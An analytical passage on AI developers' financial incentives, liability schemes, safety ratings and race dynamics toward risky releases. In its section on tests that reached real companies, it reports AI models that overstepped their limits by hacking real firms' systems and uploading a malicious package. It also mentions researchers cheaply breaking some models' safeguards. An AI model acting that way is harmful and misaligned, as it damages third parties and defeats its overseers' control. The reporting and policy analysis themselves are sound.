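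These bonds would be far too small for the worst cases. AI Frontiers estimates that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want a return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most a thirty-thousandth of the harm in the example. AI Frontiers hopes the cover will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, still a small fraction of the damage from Katrina. Charging more for unsafe practices would also have little effect on a developer that starts out paying only $10 million a year and expects to earn billions from a release.

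### Sharing the bill among developers

Friedman would make the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power and revenue. US states use a similar arrangement to protect the customers of failed insurers.

The plan would give developers a reason to watch each other. If OpenAI, at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, had to help pay for the disaster in the example, its owners would lose $12.5 billion on average from the other company's release. They would pay up to that amount to prevent it. If the two companies bargained successfully, the release would go ahead only if it added about $27.5 billion, which is nearly twice the original threshold but far below $150 billion.

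One objection is that a developer will be less careful if its competitors share the cost of its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company pay until it has nothing left, so it has as much to lose as it does now. A strict version of this rule could bankrupt a company whose safety research other developers need, so Friedman also considers letting the others contribute sooner. The company would then have less to lose, although it might have to repay them over time.

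Peer pressure also depends on developers having access to each other's models, and they guard their research closely. A developer that can't inspect a competitor's model would face the cost of an accident without being able to prevent it. And the plan has no effect unless a court first finds someone liable.

### Making the public into shareholders

Another approach is to give the people who bear the risk a share of the profits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a model called open global investment, in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in leading AI developers, and the host government would continue to regulate those developers.

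If everyone owned an equal share of the $1.5 trillion company, each person would have about $180 of stock, and the accident in the example would cost each person about $1,800. Since the owners and the victims would be the same people, they would want the release only if it added more than $150 billion.

This result depends on shares being spread very evenly. If the harm and the compensation fall equally on everyone, a person with ten times the average holding, or about $1,800 of stock, would favour the release once it added $28.5 billion. A person with a hundred times the average would need only about $16 billion, close to the threshold for owners who ignore the harm to others. Ordinary stock markets produce much greater inequality than this, because people with more savings buy more shares. A government that held shares for all its citizens could come closer to an equal division, although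 people in other countries would still be left out.

Critics of open global investment also object to giving founders and early investors a huge windfall for building something dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large gains, and that the model is compatible with strict regulation of AI companies.

Shareholders could block a release only if their shares carried enough votes. Anthropic's public shares carry at most 49.9% of general votes, so even if everyone on Earth held an equal number and opposed a release, they could not outvote the founders.

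## Do AI developers' actions fit the prediction?

If a payoff like carry shapes what AI developers do, those with the most option-like payoffs should take the most risk. Developers have different sources of funding, and their leaders have very different amounts to lose, so comparing their conduct offers a rough test.

### What the comparison with carry predicts

For financial risk, the comparison makes three predictions:

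- Developers that rely on outside investors should take more risk than developers that spend their owners' money.
- A developer worth little more than its investors put in should gamble more than one worth many times that, and should grow more cautious as its value rises.
- Decision-makers who share in the gains but have little of their own to lose should take more risk than those with a fortune in the company.

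The evidence would count against the comparison if developers with different funding took similar risks, if they took as much risk once their options were far in the money as they had before, or if a chief executive with no shares pushed ahead as fast as one with billions at stake.

| Developer | Source of money | Large claim below its strike price | What decision-makers could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
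| Anthropic | Outside investors, customers | None | About $20 billion of shares per founder |
| OpenAI | Outside investors, customers | The foundation's warrant | The foundation's shares; the chief executive received none |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | None | Shares in Alphabet |
| Meta | Its own profits | None | Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk's milestone awards | Musk's shares in SpaceX |
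| DeepSeek | At first, its founder's hedge fund | None known | The founder's own business |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work, so Liang had no outside investors to bear the losses. If DeepSeek raised money from outsiders, they would share the losses. On these criteria, xAI should take the most financial risk and early DeepSeek the least.

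Limited liability predicts that companies with few assets will take less care to avoid harming third parties than rich companies will, whoever supplied the money. Carried interest adds no separate prediction about this kind of harm.

### Spending, revenue and cash

OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing commitments are each about thirteen times annualized revenue, but they cover many years, so the table uses a single year. The capital spending plans come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), and the 2025 revenues come from the companies' annual results.

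| Company | Spending | Revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $70.7 billion of obligations due in the year after September 2026 | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026, annualized) | 104% |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026 | $201 billion in 2025 | 72% |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026 | $403 billion in 2025 | 51% |

By this measure, Anthropic, the developer with outside investors, takes the most financial risk, but its revenue is also growing much faster. Its sales rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance*. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter growth at 45%. If revenue kept growing at that rate for another year, Anthropic's ratio would be 38%, lower than Alphabet's.

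Cash flow gives the opposite ranking. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic's cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that heavy spending on data centres has turned Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) negative. Part of the difference is that Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so its suppliers pay upfront for the buildings and chips.

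Negative cash flow threatens Alphabet and Meta less than it would threaten OpenAI, because they have advertising businesses to fall back on. Even so, the carry explanation doesn't easily account for their spending. Zuckerberg controls Meta and holds much of his fortune in its ordinary shares. If he is willing to spend more than Meta's operations bring in, people can make very large bets on AI without an option-like payoff.

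Neither measure captures the spread of a developer's possible values, which is what option theory is about. Researchers who study executive pay measure that spread by share volatility, but Anthropic's shares have traded only since November, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have no traded shares of their own.

### Independent safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI developers on third-party harm. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, harms that have already occurred, and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each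 area, then averaged the six results. A score of 4 is an A, and 2 is a C.

| Company | Score | Grade | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Outside investors |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Outside investors |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Parent company |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Its own profits |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Outside investors |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Parent company |
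| xAI | 0.65 | F | SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | At first, its founder's hedge fund |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Outside investors |

The scores do not divide clearly by type of funding. Companies with outside investors have the two highest scores and the lowest. They average 1.54, compared with 1.40 for the three companies that rely on an established business. Among the four best-known developers, the two with outside investors score higher than the two without, which is the reverse of what a simple explanation based on funding would predict. With only four companies, that order would occur by chance one time in six.

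The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey have the five highest scores. Answering is one of the indicators, and it also gives the reviewers more to credit. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The scores therefore measure how open a company is as well as how careful it is.

The reviewers' own views may also have affected the scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks, which favours Anthropic. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight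 models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a separate test of how models behave as autonomous agents. DeepSeek's low score may therefore reflect how it releases its models more than who funded them.

A more direct test gives a similar ranking at the top. The research group FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while breaking xAI's and Google's cost under $300 each.

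xAI is the best case for the comparison with carry, since Musk has the most option-like awards and xAI has the lowest score of any American company. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. But xAI already had a D in the winter of 2025, before it joined SpaceX, and its fall to an F came in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. It is also hard to see how weak safeguards would help Musk reach a goal such as building data centres in space.

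The scores fit limited liability somewhat better. The four highest-rated companies are worth around a trillion dollars or more, while the lower-rated Mistral and DeepSeek are far smaller and would have less to lose in a lawsuit. SpaceX is a clear exception. Large companies can also afford bigger safety teams, and governments scrutinize them more, so the pattern would probably exist even if no developer had thought about its liability.

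### Weaker promises at four developers

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside investors, while established businesses fund Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its original safety policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put the protections in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Some of the stronger protections, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry.

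The old promise always had conditions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe an escape clause in the first version for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to reach a danger level without equivalent protections. Anthropic used to begin with strong protections and could lower them if competitors did less. Under the 2026 policy, it begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

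Williams and Freund were at first critical of the change, because a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning. They came to think the change was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would probably have broken. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a danger level, because admitting it would have triggered expensive protections or a pause. Anthropic kept all its existing protections. It now also publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, but it writes them itself, and outsiders review them only in some circumstances.

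Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, says developers once promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures and now plan to release them even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

Carried interest can't easily explain why all four developers changed course. Anthropic's option-like claims were already far in the money, and Meta and Google DeepMind had no such claims.

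### Tests that reached real companies

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models from several developers broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

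Meta and Google confirmed similar breaches, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI's incident was a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

These incidents show no pattern by how the developers are funded either. They are a poor measure of recklessness, because a developer that tests its models less, or says less about the results, will report fewer incidents. They look more like haste or carelessness, since a badly configured test is not a gamble that could make money for the owners. Several developers could be hasty or careless for the same reason.

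### OpenAI without its profit cap, and Anthropic after its offering

Comparing one developer's conduct before and after its payoff changes avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies. OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits in October 2025. If the cap had been restraining OpenAI, the company should have taken more risk afterwards.

One important change came earlier than the prediction implies, while the cap was still in force. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully raise the danger. Fortune (2025) reported that the same update made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.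 OpenAI had said in December 2024 that it planned to change its structure, so its managers may have been anticipating the new terms.

The record after the conversion is mixed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes how OpenAI paused certain training of its most advanced models in August, after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. The monitoring has a computing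 overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

That is a substantial sacrifice for a company short of computing power. Owners who keep more of the gains from a large success may be more willing to make such sacrifices for safety, but the breach and Astra's abilities are enough to explain this one. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

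OpenAI's grade in the safety index fell from C+ in winter 2025 to C in summer 2026. The 2026 score is only 0.02 below the value of a C+, so the drop is weak evidence about the cap.

Anthropic's public offering is too recent to judge its effect. Even later, a change in its safety policy will be hard to interpret, because Anthropic issued five versions of that policy between February and July 2026, before it sold any shares to the public. A better test might be whether employees with new options, whose strike price is close to the market price, push for riskier projects than colleagues who hold ordinary shares.

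### How few the cases are

Six developers with four kinds of funding are too few for a statistical test, and funding is correlated with almost everything else that might affect how much risk they take. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI risk before they had any investors. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud operate under Chinese regulation, and the index's reviewers attributed much of their scores to it. Governments have also intervened directly, so a delayed model does not always reflect its developer's own caution. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026.

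The cases can still rule out the claim that carry-like payoffs are the main cause of risk-taking. If they were, developers without them, such as Meta and Google DeepMind, should look clearly safer, and they do not. A small effect, like that of option grants on executives, would not show up in so few cases.

### Racing with ordinary shares

Competition can lead developers to cut precautions even if nobody holds an option. Suppose two equally capable developers can each spend three months on extra safety tests or skip them. Whoever releases first earns $100 billion. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one skips the tests, it has a 90% chance. Each developer that skips them adds two percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each company $200 billion. Both could pay that sum, and both value every dollar equally, so their payoffs are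 straight lines.

The table shows one developer's average payoff in billions of dollars.

| | Competitor tests | Competitor skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 50 | 6 |
| Skip | 86 | 42 |

Skipping pays $36 billion more whatever the competitor does, so both skip and each expects $42 billion. Had both tested, each would have expected $50 billion. A developer is tempted to skip whenever

increase in chance of winning × prize > increase in chance of accident × own loss

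Here the left side is $40 billion and the right side is $4 billion. The accident would have to cost the developer more than $2 trillion to change its decision. Limited liability strengthens the temptation by capping the developer's loss, but the temptation would exist without it. The table would be the same if both companies replaced every option with ordinary shares.

A developer with no competitor would win the prize whether or not it ran the tests, so skipping them would only expose it to the accident. It would run them as long as the three-month delay cost less than $4 billion.

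The commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follow this logic closely. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them and to delay until it can. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

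Racing also explains why developers with different funding weakened their promises in similar ways. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that without regulation, no company can slow down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A company that only wanted more profit could also use competition as an excuse, so the developers' stated reasons are weaker evidence than the pattern they have in common. Funding also affects how many developers are in the race, since OpenAI and Anthropic could not afford to compete with Alphabet without outside investors.

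### Why not wait?

Option theory gives a reason to expect AI developers to wait rather than race. A company that can invest now or later holds a "real option", and uncertainty makes that option more valuable to keep. If a project might turn out to be worthless and the money can't be recovered, the company gains by waiting to learn more. So the effect of uncertainty on an option's value, which encourages a GP to take risks, gives the owner of an untried technology a reason to delay.

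Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, tries to explain why the United States and China are instead hurrying towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could perform all human cognitive tasks. In the model, one side deploys first and the other follows. V is the value of AGI, I the cost of building it, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and S the follower's share of the value. The average payoffs are

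leader = (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × πV − (1 − π) × D

Both sides suffer the catastrophe no matter who caused it. The expected loss from it is therefore the same whether a side leads or follows, so it cancels out when the side compares the two.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), building AGI costs $100 billion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side $10 trillion. If AGI is worth $1 trillion, the leader loses $1.3 trillion on average and the follower loses $2 trillion. Each side would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

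Leading beats following whenever V exceeds I/π, or $125 billion. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D)/π, or about $2.6 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the upper limit would rise to about $25 trillion, but the lower limit would stay at $125 billion.

The result assumes that the other side will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. If one side's patience led the other to wait as well, or gave it time to make its system safer, the harm from a disaster would no longer cancel out. The winner-takes-all assumption is also doubtful for ordinary releases, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell competing models today. It better suits a system that could improve itself and keep its owner permanently ahead. Anthropic has something like this in mind, according to Mowshowitz, who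 reads its prospectus as saying that it will lose to competitors unless it can use AI to build better AI.

Despite the paper's title, its model makes little use of option pricing. Volatility appears in neither threshold, so the model can't show how much uncertainty would normally delay deployment. The players are indifferent to risk, and their payoffs rise linearly with V. They hurry because they fear losing, as in the simpler race.

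Tan proposes sharing the prize or making the leader liable for more of the harm. If both sides received half of V, neither would gain by leading. Liability is less promising. When the winner takes everything, the leader's private liability would have to equal the full $10 trillion for the two thresholds to meet, which no developer could pay. (The paper's own formula gives a required liability of zero in this case, which does not follow from its thresholds.)

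The model also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because a higher estimate of D leaves the lower threshold unchanged. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach is a partial counterexample. But OpenAI paused only some training, and the breach threatened its own reputation and legal position, a kind of private loss that does discourage a leader in the model.

### Founders who expect to be safer than their competitors

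The race becomes more intense if each side thinks it is the safer one. In Tan's model, a developer that believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than a competitor's gains an extra

D × (π_self − π_rival)

from going first, which the paper calls the saviour premium. With the same numbers, a belief that one's own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the competitor's 79% is worth $100 billion. That covers the whole cost of building AGI, so the developer would want to lead even if AGI had no commercial value. A larger catastrophe makes the premium larger, so the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to build it.

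Several founders have made such arguments. Tan cites Dario Amodei's view that being at the frontier gives Anthropic more influence over the industry's safety standards, and Musk's claim that he founded xAI to correct the faults of OpenAI's and Google's systems. Sam Altman has argued that releasing models gradually helps society adapt and that democratic countries should lead.

Such a belief can be correct, and the world is safer if a careful developer replaces a careless one. But the developers can't all be the safest, and xAI's rating gives little support to Musk's claim. Even a developer that is right about its competitors can do harm if its entry makes everyone hurry. Suppose one developer working alone would build a system with a 79% chance of being safe. A more careful developer would reach 80% without competition, but only 78% in a race. If it enters and wins, a catastrophe becomes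 more likely than if it had stayed out.

Beliefs explain some conduct that pay can't. Altman leads one of the fastest-moving developers although he received no shares in its conversion. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its models, including for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A company interested only in its share price would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

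Founders who race because they distrust their competitors should be willing to stop if everyone else does. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under terms that each can verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until they do, the offers don't require them to give anything up, so a developer that cared only about profit could make the same offers.
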